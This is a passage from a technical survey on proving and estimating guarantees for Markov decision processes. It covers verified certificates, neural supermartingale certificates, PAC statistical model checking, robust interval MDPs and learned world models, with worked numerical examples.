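The repaired test is sound. Suppose the robot always takes a promise-keeping action that can lower its rank, and stops at the goal or in any state where L is 0. From every other state it has some chance of reaching the goal within a bounded number of steps, so in a finite model it stops with probability 1. The expected value of L never falls along the way, and L is 1 at the goal and 0 at every other stopping state, so the robot reaches the goal with probability at least the value of L at the start.

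For lower bounds on the *minimal* probability, the rank must account for every action, not only the best one, because the bound has to hold under the policy that minimizes that probability. That policy waits at the closed junction, so the rank there is infinite and the only valid lower bound is 0, which is the true minimum.

### Correcting a fit that almost passes

A function fitted by regression will hardly ever satisfy the inequality in every state, but a small violation can be repaired. Suppose that no update raises J by more than δ, so TJ ≤ J + δ everywhere. With discounting, adding a constant c to J adds only γc to its update. Hence

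T(J + c) = TJ + γc ≤ J + δ + γc,

and the right-hand side equals J + c if c = δ/(1 − γ). So J + δ/(1 − γ) is a valid upper bound. If no update lowers J by more than δ either, J − δ/(1 − γ) is a valid lower bound, since the discounted equation has only one solution and the mirrored test is therefore safe. At γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.001 widens the bounds by 0.1 on each side.

In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), one experiment ran an unverified implementation of value iteration, then a single verified iteration. The verified iteration needs no assumptions about the program that produced its input, so it offers a way to trust a fast program's results with little extra computation.

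Without discounting, adding a constant c to J also adds c to its update, so the violation remains. The correction has to shrink as the process moves forward. Let w be a function that is 0 at the goal and in dead ends and elsewhere satisfies

w(s) ≥ 1 + max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · w(s′).

Adding δw to J adds at most δ(w − 1) to the update, and so

T(J + δw) ≤ J + δ + δ(w − 1) = J + δw.

This makes J + δw a valid upper bound, provided that J is correct at the goal and the corrected function is never negative. The function w bounds the expected number of steps until the process stops, under the policy that delays stopping the longest. If the junction robot cannot wait, it stops after at most 20 steps, so with a δ of 0.001 the correction at the junction is 0.02. The same reasoning applies to discounting, since a process that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on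 average.

The correction can be large. The robot stuck in sand needs a million steps on average when p is one in a million, so w is a million and even a δ of one millionth adds 1 to the bound. If the robot at the junction may wait, no w works, because the inequality would require w ≥ 1 + w. A suitable w exists only if every policy eventually stops, so a user has to deal with end components first. This condition is needed only for the correction. A fit that already satisfies the original inequality is a valid upper bound even if the robot can wait forever.

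Both corrections assume that δ bounds the violation in every state. The largest violation in a million randomly chosen states is easy to compute, but it can't be used as δ, for the same reason that sampled constraints were not enough in the corridor.

### Checking a table of values

If the model has few enough states to list, a program can test the inequalities at each one. Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm so that it produces a certificate for a lower and an upper bound along with its answer. They also wrote a separate checker that uses exact fractions and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Anyone who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust Storm's numerical algorithms. Checking the certificates during development also helped them find and fix bugs in their code.

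Ordinary floating-point results often fail the exact check, because a rounding error in the last digit can put a value on the wrong side of an inequality. To prevent this, Chatterjee and colleagues rounded each bound in its safe direction and moved each value only part of the way towards its update. The partial updates slow convergence, but they make the values eventually rise or fall strictly, so a rounding error is less likely to push a value past its update.

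Their tests limited each run to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Policy iteration in exact arithmetic and the best version of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances, and each solved many that the other could not. Producing the certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time for models with more than 10 million. Exact policy iteration took up to about twice as long with certificates as without them, and interval iteration typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

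The verified checker needed a few seconds for models of about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the files. It checks the certificate against the list of states and transitions that Storm built, so if Storm translates the user's model description incorrectly, the certificate is valid for the wrong model.

These certificates still contain at least one number per state, so they make an answer more trustworthy but don't make larger models tractable. Chatterjee and colleagues list decision diagrams and partial exploration as extensions they have not yet developed.

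### Checking every state without listing them

Some models have enough structure for a program to find the worst violation over all states without checking each one. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) verifies an algorithm by Guestrin and colleagues that does this for factored MDPs, in which each variable's next value depends on only a few other variables.

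The example is a ring of computers, each either working or broken. At every step, an administrator can restart one machine, which will then certainly work in the next step. Otherwise, a machine's chance of working depends on its own state and its predecessor's in the ring. Each working machine earns a reward of 1 per step. The fitted value function has a constant and one weight for each machine, so with n machines it has n + 1 weights for 2ⁿ states.

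For any fixed action, the expected contribution of machine i to the next state's value depends only on machines i and i − 1. The difference between J and its update is therefore a sum of small functions,

f₁(x_n, x₁) + f₂(x₁, x₂) + f₃(x₂, x₃) + …,

where x_i is the state of machine i. To find the largest value of this sum, a procedure known as variable elimination removes one machine at a time. Only f₂ and f₃ depend on x₂, so the program replaces them with

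e(x₁, x₃) = max over x₂ of [ f₂(x₁, x₂) + f₃(x₂, x₃) ],

a table with four entries. It then removes x₃ in the same way, and so on round the ring. With 30 machines, this takes a few hundred evaluations instead of a billion. The saving depends on the sparse connections, because in a model where every variable affects many others the intermediate tables themselves grow exponentially.

The algorithm uses this procedure in each round of policy iteration. It writes the policy as an ordered list of rules of the form "if these machines are in these states, restart that one". A linear program fits the weights to the current policy by minimising the largest error over all states. Variable elimination keeps that program small by adding auxiliary unknowns in place of the exponentially many constraints. The algorithm then derives a new greedy list of rules and computes its exact Bellman error one rule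 at a time, checking each rule only on the states that no earlier rule matches.

If the weights stop changing, a theorem limits the distance between the fitted and true values to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the final Bellman error. The same bound applies to the greedy policy's loss. The experiments used γ = 0.9, which makes the factor 18. The bound is far more useful here than it was for the junction robot, because the values can be as high as 190 with 19 machines. A Bellman error of 0.5 would still guarantee a result within 9 of the optimum.

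The largest experiment had 19 machines (524,288 states) and 20 actions, and took 92 seconds. To fit one policy, a linear program that listed every state would have needed over a million constraints, while the compact one had 79,978. With 15 machines, there were 32,768 states and 48,778 constraints, and the run took 35 seconds. The larger experiment therefore had 16 times as many states but took less than three times as long. The weights settled after five rounds in every run. Beyond 19 machines, the linear programming solver SoPlex could no longer find an exact fractional solution.

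Schäffeler and Abdulaziz check SoPlex's answers instead of verifying SoPlex itself. For each linear program, SoPlex also supplies a solution to the dual program, which a short verified calculation uses to confirm that the answer is optimal, rejecting it if it is wrong. The development is about 20,000 lines long, two thirds of which deal with generating executable code. The work also exposed gaps in the published algorithm. One definition left out variables that affect the default action, and different parts of the linear program could accidentally share auxiliary unknowns.

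Half a million states is modest for a model checker, and the certificates for tables also covered models of that size. The advantage of the factored method is that its running time grows slowly. However, its guarantee is for discounted reward, which limits its use for formal requirements. A sum of one term per machine also cannot represent, for example, that two neighbouring failures are worse than two distant ones. Features that cover several machines can represent this, but they make the tables in variable elimination larger.

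### Neural certificates for continuous states

Control engineers often model a system with continuous quantities, such as an angle and a speed, so it has infinitely many states. They usually want a guarantee for one policy rather than for all policies. The inequality then needs no maximum over actions, and a function that satisfies it is a supermartingale, which means its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value.

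*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) trained neural networks of this kind to prove that a policy stabilises a system. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added an unsafe region. To prove that a policy reaches a target with probability at least p without first entering the unsafe region, they look for a continuous function V with four properties:

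- V is at least 0 everywhere;
- V is at most 1 in every initial state;
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state;
- outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

Multiplying V by 1 − p gives the upper-bound certificate from before. The scaled function is at least 1 in the unsafe region and at most 1 − p at the start, and it never rises in expectation, so the system enters the unsafe region before the target with probability at most 1 − p. The required decrease replaces the ranking function. Since V starts at 1 or below and cannot become negative, it can fall by ε for at most 1/ε steps on average. The system therefore cannot avoid both the unsafe region and the target forever, so it reaches the target whenever it does not enter the unsafe region first. The method cannot prove p = 1 if there is an unsafe region, because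 V would have to be infinite there.

A learner and a verifier search for V together. The learner trains one network for V and another for the policy, using the four properties at sampled points. The verifier then tries to prove the properties everywhere. If it finds a point where one of them fails, it returns that point to the learner as a counterexample. The policy may change during the search, so the guarantee covers the final policy.

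The verifier cannot test infinitely many points, so it divides the state space into small cells and uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving by a distance d changes a function by at most K · d. If the inequality holds at the centre of a cell by a large enough margin, it holds throughout the cell. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells must be. For a required probability of 99.9999%, V must rise from 1 in the initial states to one million in the unsafe ones, which makes it extremely steep.

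In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In a worked example with a probability of 99.99%, the cells can then be more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, so two dimensions need over 3,600 times fewer cells. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants. For a small example network, the usual method of multiplying the layers' bounds gives 10. They reduce this to 4 by weighting the neurons by their influence on the output and using a property of common activation functions.

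They compared their verifier with their own implementation of the earlier verifier on four tasks with two-dimensional states. Both networks had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They ran each setting ten times, with a limit of 30 minutes per run, and counted the setting as a failure if three or more runs ran out of time.

| Task | Earlier verifier: highest probability | Time | Logarithmic verifier: time for 99.9999% |
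|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 699 s | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | – | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 80% | 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 252 s | 137 s |

Higher dimensions were much harder. On one task with a three-dimensional state, the method verified a probability of 99.9999% in about 450 seconds. On another, it verified 99.99% in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. In a preliminary test with four dimensions, it verified probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs. Higher dimensions are harder because the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension needs 100 divisions, two dimensions give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and ten give 10²⁰. Local refinement, which splits cells only where the inequality is in doubt, delays this growth but does not prevent it.

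Logic solvers can check such inequalities without a grid, but Badings and colleagues note that they do not scale to large networks. Another option is interval-bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and returns a range that must contain every output. Badings and colleagues use it for part of their check, and *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) uses it to verify certificates for continuous-time systems, including a pendulum controlled by a neural network. The output ranges are quick to compute but become loose when the input range is wide, so this method also has to divide the state space.

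### Can the learner's own value function be the certificate?

The neural certificates above are additional networks, trained only for the proof. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network to estimate their policy's value function, and using that network would avoid training another. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, the exact discounted value function of a policy that satisfies its requirement contains a certificate. The result covers all ω-regular requirements, and finite, countably infinite and continuous state spaces.

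They write a requirement as one or more pairs of sets (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits B infinitely often whenever it visits A infinitely often. A certificate for a pair is a function W that is never negative, never rises in expectation outside B, and falls by at least ε in expectation at every state in A but not in B. W may rise inside B. If runs had a positive probability of visiting A infinitely often after their last visit to B, the expected decreases in W would add up without limit, which is impossible because W is never negative. The probability of such a run is therefore 0.

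The first of their two rewards pays 1 for every step in B, and also for every step in the region from which the policy will never visit A or B again. The certificate is W = 1/(1 − γ) − V, the gap between the highest conceivable value and the policy's value. Outside the rewarded states, a state's value equals γ times the expected value of the next state, so the value rises in expectation as the system approaches its reward, and W falls. For the junction robot on the slow route, with a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, a state n steps from the goal has

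W = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ),

which falls by γⁿ⁻¹ with each step. The discounting, which caused so much trouble for formal requirements earlier, here produces the steady decrease that the proof needs.

The first reward requires that, from every state in A outside B, the policy's expected time to reach the rewarded states is at most some number H. The guaranteed decrease is then (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. This reward also requires knowing from which states the policy will never reach A or B. The second reward avoids this requirement by giving a bonus in B and a penalty in the rest of A, and by discounting only the steps with a bonus or penalty. But the bonus must exceed the penalty by a factor that grows exponentially with the bound on the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B.

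Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a slippery 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight temporal requirements, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, and solved a linear system for the exact values. All certificates for the satisfactory policies passed the check and all those for the others failed, in agreement with PRISM. One of the failing policies satisfied its requirement with probability 0.83, but the certificates cannot show this because they can only prove satisfaction with probability 1.

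A model checker can do the same job with exact values on a grid this small, so the harder question is whether a learned approximation would pass the check. If every fitted value may be wrong by up to η, the expected change from one step to the next may be wrong by up to 2η. A guaranteed decrease of ε therefore survives only if η is below ε/2. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, the error must be below about 0.0000002 in every state, on a scale where values go up to 100. In the region from which the policy never reaches A or B, the exact W is constant. This leaves no margin for error, so a network whose values varied even slightly there would rise somewhere and fail the check.

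A network can be a certificate without matching the value function this closely, because it only has to satisfy the inequalities. One could start from the learned value function and continue training it on the inequalities, with counterexamples from a verifier, as Žikelić and colleagues do for reach-avoid requirements. The verifier would still have to cover every state. Abate and colleagues leave neural approximation to future work.

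## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities are unknown?

All the bounds and certificates above require transition probabilities as input. For a real robot, these come from observed runs, and any finite set of runs is compatible with many models. A guarantee based on samples therefore has to allow for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. A result is called probably approximately correct (PAC) if its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

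### Estimating the risk of one fixed policy

Statistical model checking simulates the policy's induced Markov chain n times and reports the share of runs that satisfy the requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share is off by more than ε with probability at most 2 · exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, about 26,500 runs are enough. The formula does not include the number of states, so the same number of runs is enough for a model with 22 states or 10³⁰ states.

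The method is weak on rare failures because ε is an absolute error. By this formula, estimating a crash probability to within one in a million at 95% confidence takes 1.8 trillion runs. Far fewer runs are enough to bound the risk if none of them crashes. If each run crashes with probability p, the probability of no crashes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁶ this falls to 5% at about 3 million runs, so 3 million runs without a crash show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million. If one run crashes, the same conclusion takes about 4.7 million runs. Importance sampling can reduce these numbers by making failures more frequent in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards, but it requires changing the simulator's probabilities, which can't be done with a physical robot.

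If a requirement has no time limit, one must also decide when to stop each run. For the robot stuck in sand, if p is one in a million, cutting runs off after 4.6 million steps leaves 1% of them undecided, which adds at most 0.01 to the error. The 26,500 runs then take about 26 billion steps in total. Someone who does not know p cannot tell that 4.6 million steps are enough.

### Why sampled policies give only lower bounds

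In an MDP, the runs also depend on the policy. Sampling many policies gives only a lower bound on the maximum, as it does when the model is known. Brázdil and colleagues point out that the same is true of tools that make every choice at random.

Suppose that in the earlier system, which makes 30 yes/no decisions in a row, exactly one combination leads to a crash. Some policy then always crashes. If the simulator makes each decision by a coin toss, it crashes less than once in a billion runs on average. A sample of a million policies has about a 0.1% chance of containing the dangerous one.

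Even the lower bound becomes less reliable when many policies are compared. Testing 1,000 policies at 99% confidence each should produce about ten wrong intervals, and a policy whose success was overestimated is especially likely to come out as the best. Dividing the allowed error probability among the 1,000 tests fixes this, but raises the number of runs needed per policy from 26,500 to about 61,000.

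### Learning bounds that cover every policy

An upper bound on the maximum requires information about every action that might affect it. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives a way to compute such a bound for an MDP that the algorithm can only sample. The algorithm is given the start state and a positive lower bound, p_min, on the nonzero transition probabilities. As it samples, it receives the list of available actions in the current state and the next state after each action.

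The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each successor. After n trials, it takes the observed share of a successor and subtracts a safety margin

c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) ),

where δ_T is the allowed error probability for this one transition. The result is a lower estimate of the transition probability, or 0 if the difference is negative. These lower estimates add up to less than 1. For the lower bound on a state's value, the algorithm assumes that the unassigned probability leads to failure, and for the upper bound that it leads to success.

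Ashok and colleagues illustrate this with an action that leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. Suppose only one of the first five trials reaches the goal. With δ_T = 0.1, the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on success falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 trials, the margin is below 0.05 and the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

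End components need a separate statistical test. If an action can lead out of a set of states, it does so with probability at least p_min, so the chance that n trials all stay in the set is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. In the junction robot's model, the smallest positive probability, p_min, is 0.1. If waiting could lead out of the set, the chance that 66 waits would all stay in it would be below 0.001. After 66 such waits, the algorithm can treat waiting as an end component.

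The algorithm alternates between simulation and value iteration on the bounds, using the current bounds to guide the next simulations much as BRTDP does. The first round of value iteration is allowed an error probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. Each round divides its allowed error probability among all transitions seen so far. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and receive an interval, possibly as wide as 0 to 1, that contains the true maximum with probability at least 1 − δ.

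The second algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues, a variant of delayed Q-learning, also gives both bounds. It stores a fixed number of values for each state and action, however many successors there are, and changes a value only after collecting a large batch of samples. Ashok and colleagues calculated the size of these batches. For the action with two equally likely outcomes, the first update comes after more than 10⁹ steps. For the consensus benchmark, which has 272 states, it comes after about 10³³⁸ steps. Even at one step per nanosecond, the age of the universe would allow only about 10²⁶. In the revised article, Brázdil and colleagues present their algorithm mainly as a proof that such guarantees are possible.

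Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on 11 MDPs for 30 minutes each, running 10,000 simulations between rounds of value iteration. In a second version, they also gave the algorithm the number of successors of each action. The table gives the final gap between the bounds for six of the MDPs.

| Model | States | Gap, number of successors known | Gap, number unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
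| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| philosophers | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| csma | 1,038 | 0.001 | 0.285 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 0 | 0.026 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.006 | 1 |

The gap fell below 0.01 on all 11 MDPs with the extra information, while without it the gap fell below 0.1 on five and stayed at 1 on two. The extra information makes such a large difference because an algorithm that has found every successor no longer has to allow for unknown ones. For instance, if all successors of an action have the value 1, the action has the value 1 whatever the probabilities are, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate them. On the rabin model, the algorithm produced its interval of width 0.026 after visiting 4% of the states, so it also avoided building most of the model.

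### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Without p_min, no number of samples would be enough. Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and its only action is to push, which opens the door with probability p each time. If p is 0, the robot never gets through, but if p is one in a billion, it eventually gets through with probability 1. A million failed pushes hardly help to tell these cases apart, because they would occur with probability 99.9% even in the second case. If the user knows that no positive probability in the model is below 0.001, then 6,905 failed pushes show with 99.9% confidence that p is 0.

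Discounting removes the difficulty because confusing a p of 0 with a very small p barely changes the value. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for getting through is worth 0 if p is 0 and about 0.0000001 if p is one in a billion. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) give this explanation for the difference between the two kinds of objective in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. When small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the value, as with discounted rewards or a fixed time limit, the number of samples need not depend on the transition probabilities.

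Whether a user can know p_min depends on the application. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where bounds on the rates are typically known, and models in PRISM's language, where a program can read the bound from the description. A delivery robot has no such description. If its designer sets p_min to 0.001 and some fault has a probability of 0.0001, the guarantee no longer holds, and the output doesn't show this. Setting p_min ten times lower to be safe makes the test for end components take about ten times as many trials.

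Deciding whether a requirement holds takes the further assumption that the true value is not exactly equal to the required threshold. Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020) make this assumption in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*. They learn upper and lower bounds for each action, always try the action with the highest upper bound, and stop when the interval for the maximum lies entirely on one side of the threshold. For requirements without a time limit, they check the requirement and its negation together over longer and longer horizons until one of them is settled. The junction robot's requirement violates the assumption, because it allows a crash probability of at most 0.1 and the true maximum is 0.1. An exact model checker confirms the requirement, but the interval from samples would have to keep shrinking forever.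 Values close to the threshold also take many more samples to decide. By Hoeffding's bound at 99% confidence, 265 samples of a single action are enough if its success probability is 0.1 away from the threshold, but 2.6 million are needed if it is 0.001 away.

### Which temporal requirements can be learned at all?

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) generalize the door problem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They consider algorithms that, in every finite MDP, find a policy within ε of the best success probability with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always settled whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is therefore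 learnable, but "reach the goal eventually" and "never enter the danger area" are not.

The proof uses two MDPs that look alike. In both, a robot stands in front of two doors, and pushing either of them has no effect most of the time. In the first MDP, the left door opens with probability p at each push and leads to the goal, while the right door opens with probability p and leads to a trap. In the second MDP the two doors are swapped. The best policy always pushes the right kind of door and succeeds with probability 1, while a robot that always pushes the other one succeeds with probability 0. As long as no door has opened, the learner has no information about which MDP it is in, so it fails in at least one of them with probability at least ½. All N samples are uneventful with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping the probability of failure at or below δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ,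 or

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 10⁻⁶. Both MDPs have the same small numbers of states and actions whatever p is, so no sample size computed from those numbers can be large enough for every p. A simulator that can start from any state does not help.

To extend the argument to other formulas, Yang and colleagues show that every formula without a fixed time limit has a pattern of behaviour that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula holds. For "never enter the danger area", the pattern is a series of safe steps, because the next step could always enter the danger area. They build the two MDPs so that the robot repeats this pattern while it waits for a door to open.

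They also ran several published learning algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, whose reward schemes appeared earlier. They varied the probability p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For every p, the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p required more samples. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell whether a given number of samples is enough.

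The theorem does not contradict the results of Ashok and colleagues, because an interval that may be as wide as 0 to 1 does not guarantee a policy within ε, and a known p_min excludes the MDPs with very small p that the theorem's proof relies on. Yang and colleagues list other ways around the theorem, such as giving the requirement a deadline or discounting the logic. A deadline sacrifices little for a machine with a limited service life. "No crash within ten years of operation" is learnable in principle and is arguably what the owner wanted to know, but if the deadline is billions of steps, the number of samples needed is enormous, even though it is polynomial.

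Perez and colleagues assume knowledge of T instead of p_min, where T is the number of steps a run needs to show its long-term behaviour. Under every memoryless deterministic policy, a run has probability at least 1 − ε of entering a set of states it can no longer leave and visiting each of them at least twice within T steps. For the junction robot, T is about 21, since the slow route takes 20 steps and the robot then stays at the goal.

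The algorithm treats an action in a state as unknown until the robot has tried it there k times, and models unknown actions as leading straight to success. It computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. The policy therefore either succeeds or leads the robot to an unknown action. When the policy can no longer reach any unknown action within T steps, the algorithm stops, and the policy is within 6ε of the optimum with high probability.

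The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other parameters, but it can still be very large. The proof requires each transition probability to be accurate to within ε divided by T and by the number of states. For the junction robot and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.00002. By Hoeffding's bound, that accuracy takes over 3 billion trials of each action, even at 90% confidence, and yields a policy within 0.06 of the best. Perez and colleagues also give a formula that bounds T using p_min. With p_min = 0.1 and 22 states, the bound is about 2 × 10²⁴ steps, while T is actually 21, so a user needs to know T itself, not just p_min. In most applications, finding T is at least as hard as answering the original question.

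### Computing with ranges of probabilities

The counts of Ashok and colleagues amount to a range for every transition probability. A model with such ranges is an interval MDP, one kind of robust MDP. In a robust MDP, the user specifies a set of possible transition functions instead of a single one. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the model as a game. The robot chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the transition probabilities within the permitted set. The worst-case Bellman update for reaching a goal is

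new V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′) · V(s′),

where P runs over all distributions that fit the ranges for state s and action a. Replacing the minimum by a maximum gives the best case.

When transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals, the worst and best cases are easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to the goal (value 1) with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, to a corridor (value 0.6) with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and to a crash (value 0) with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The lower bounds add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to distribute. In the worst case, the crash gets as much of this as its interval allows, 0.15, and the corridor gets the remaining 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value is 0.68. In the best case, the goal gets 0.3 and the corridor gets 0.05, and the value is 0.89.

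If every range contains the true probability, the true maximum lies between the worst-case and best-case values, and the policy that is optimal in the worst case achieves at least the worst-case value in the real system. When the ranges come from samples and are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, both statements hold with that probability. To verify a safety requirement under every policy, a model checker instead computes the highest crash probability over all of the robot's policies and all transition probabilities within the ranges.

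The ranges should not include 0 unless the transition is known to be impossible. If the door in the earlier example opens with a probability between 0 and 0.001, the bounds on the probability of getting through are 0 and 1. Raising the lower end of the range to one in a billion makes both bounds 1. Suilen and colleagues note that standard algorithms for robust MDPs usually assume that all transition functions in the set allow the same transitions, and that statistical model checking offers ways to avoid this assumption, such as the test with p_min.

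Small ranges for the transition probabilities can lead to a large range for the result over many steps. Suppose a robot crashes with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the crash probability lies between 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 86% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). For a single fixed policy, simulating complete runs avoids this problem, because 26,500 runs of 1,000 steps give the total crash probability to within 0.01. The ranges are worth using when the result has to cover all policies.

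Better statistical methods can reduce the number of samples needed. Hoeffding's bound requires about 7.4 million samples to confine the estimate of the risk per step to a range of width 0.001 at 95% confidence, because it allows for events that happen half the time. If the true risk is 0.0015, an exact calculation with the binomial distribution needs only around 25,000. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) criticise the statistical methods in leading algorithms as naive. Their improvements reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude in experiments.

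Computing with the ranges the samples actually produced further reduces the number of samples needed. The alternative is to fix the accuracy in advance, using a theorem that bounds how much the result can change if every probability is off by a given amount. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) rejects this approach for long-run average rewards. Such a theorem has to cover the most sensitive model of a given size, so it requires extreme accuracy everywhere, and the number of samples becomes impractical beyond a handful of states. In a particular model, many transitions hardly matter, such as those in regions the robot almost never enters. The paper's method therefore samples the transitions with more influence on the result more often, and derives the error from the individual ranges.

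Independent ranges can also make the bound too pessimistic. Suppose a robot's wheels slip to the left with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise to the right. It has to pass one gate that requires a left slip and then another that requires a right slip. It succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is at least 0.09. An interval MDP allows q to differ between the gates, so its worst case is 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. This lower bound is correct but only a ninth of the true worst case. Robust MDPs can express that the two probabilities are linked. For discounted rewards, however, evaluating even one given policy is then NP-hard in general, whereas it takes polynomial time with independent ranges.

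Computing the worst case may also be the wrong approach when some conditions are much more likely than others. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone whose transition probabilities depend on the weather. With historical weather data, an operator can estimate the probability that the drone can fly safely on a random day, instead of planning for the worst weather recorded. The estimate depends on future weather resembling the data.

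### Ranges from abstraction

Ranges can also cover the differences between states that a modeller has merged. A solver that explores states one by one had to visit nearly all of a million rooms, each with its own probability of success. If a modeller can prove that all these probabilities lie between 0.40 and 0.45, a single abstract state with this range can replace the million rooms, and the result is off by at most 0.05. Many researchers in control theory similarly divide a continuous system's space of positions and speeds into cells, make each cell a state, and use ranges to cover the differences between points in the same cell.

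The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the abstract model may be too large to build, but a learner can sample from it without building it. After each simulated step, a program moves the system to the centre of the cell it has landed in, which has the same effect as sampling the finite model. If the probability of success has the Lipschitz constant K, then rounding by at most a distance r at each of H steps changes that probability by at most H · K · r. With K = 2 and r = 0.001, the error is at most 0.02 for a task of 10 steps, but for 1,000 steps the bound is 2, which is useless for a probability. Sampling saves memory, but the learner still has to visit the cells that matter often enough, so the dependence on dimension remains.

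### Learned world models

A world model predicts what will happen in an agent's surroundings after each action. In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) verify systems that need several such models at once. Their main example is a robotic arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model describes how the arm picks the coat from a peg. A second describes how a machine-learning component judges whether the person is comfortable, and a third describes the controller that chooses this component's classifier. The fourth describes the dressing itself, during which the robot cannot observe the person's true state.

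The models depend on one another. The first gives the probability of picking up the coat within 90 seconds, which is a parameter of the fourth. The second and third each require the other's results, because the accuracy of the judgements affects which classifier the controller chooses, and that choice affects the accuracy. Calinescu and colleagues built a tool that analyses these dependencies and calls model checkers, numerical solvers and statistical procedures in a suitable order.

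People wrote the states and transitions of these models in PRISM's language, and data supply only certain numbers, such as the success rate of a grasp, so they are not world models in the usual machine-learning sense. This restriction makes verification possible, but the numbers still contain sampling errors. Suppose the arm succeeds in 90 of 100 test grasps, and picking up the coat fails only if three independent attempts all fail. With a success rate of 0.9, the probability of failure is 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.82 to 0.95, so the probability of failure could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.005. A model checker that receives only the estimate 0.9 computes exactly 0.001, which is misleading because it leaves out this uncertainty.

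PAC methods do not directly apply to neural world models, which learn the transitions, often from camera images. These methods count how often an action in a given state has led to each successor, but a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice, so almost every count would be 0 or 1. The network's average prediction error on test data does not bound its error in any particular state, so it cannot replace a PAC guarantee. Optimising a policy inside the model may also steer it towards states where the model is too optimistic.

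Even a uniform bound on the error would have to be extremely small to give a useful guarantee over many steps. Suppose that for every state and action, the next state the network predicts differs from the real one with probability at most 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one such error can reach 63%. A model checker could prove that a policy never crashes the robot in such a model, and the robot might still crash in more than half of its real runs.

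## How can a trained policy be model checked?

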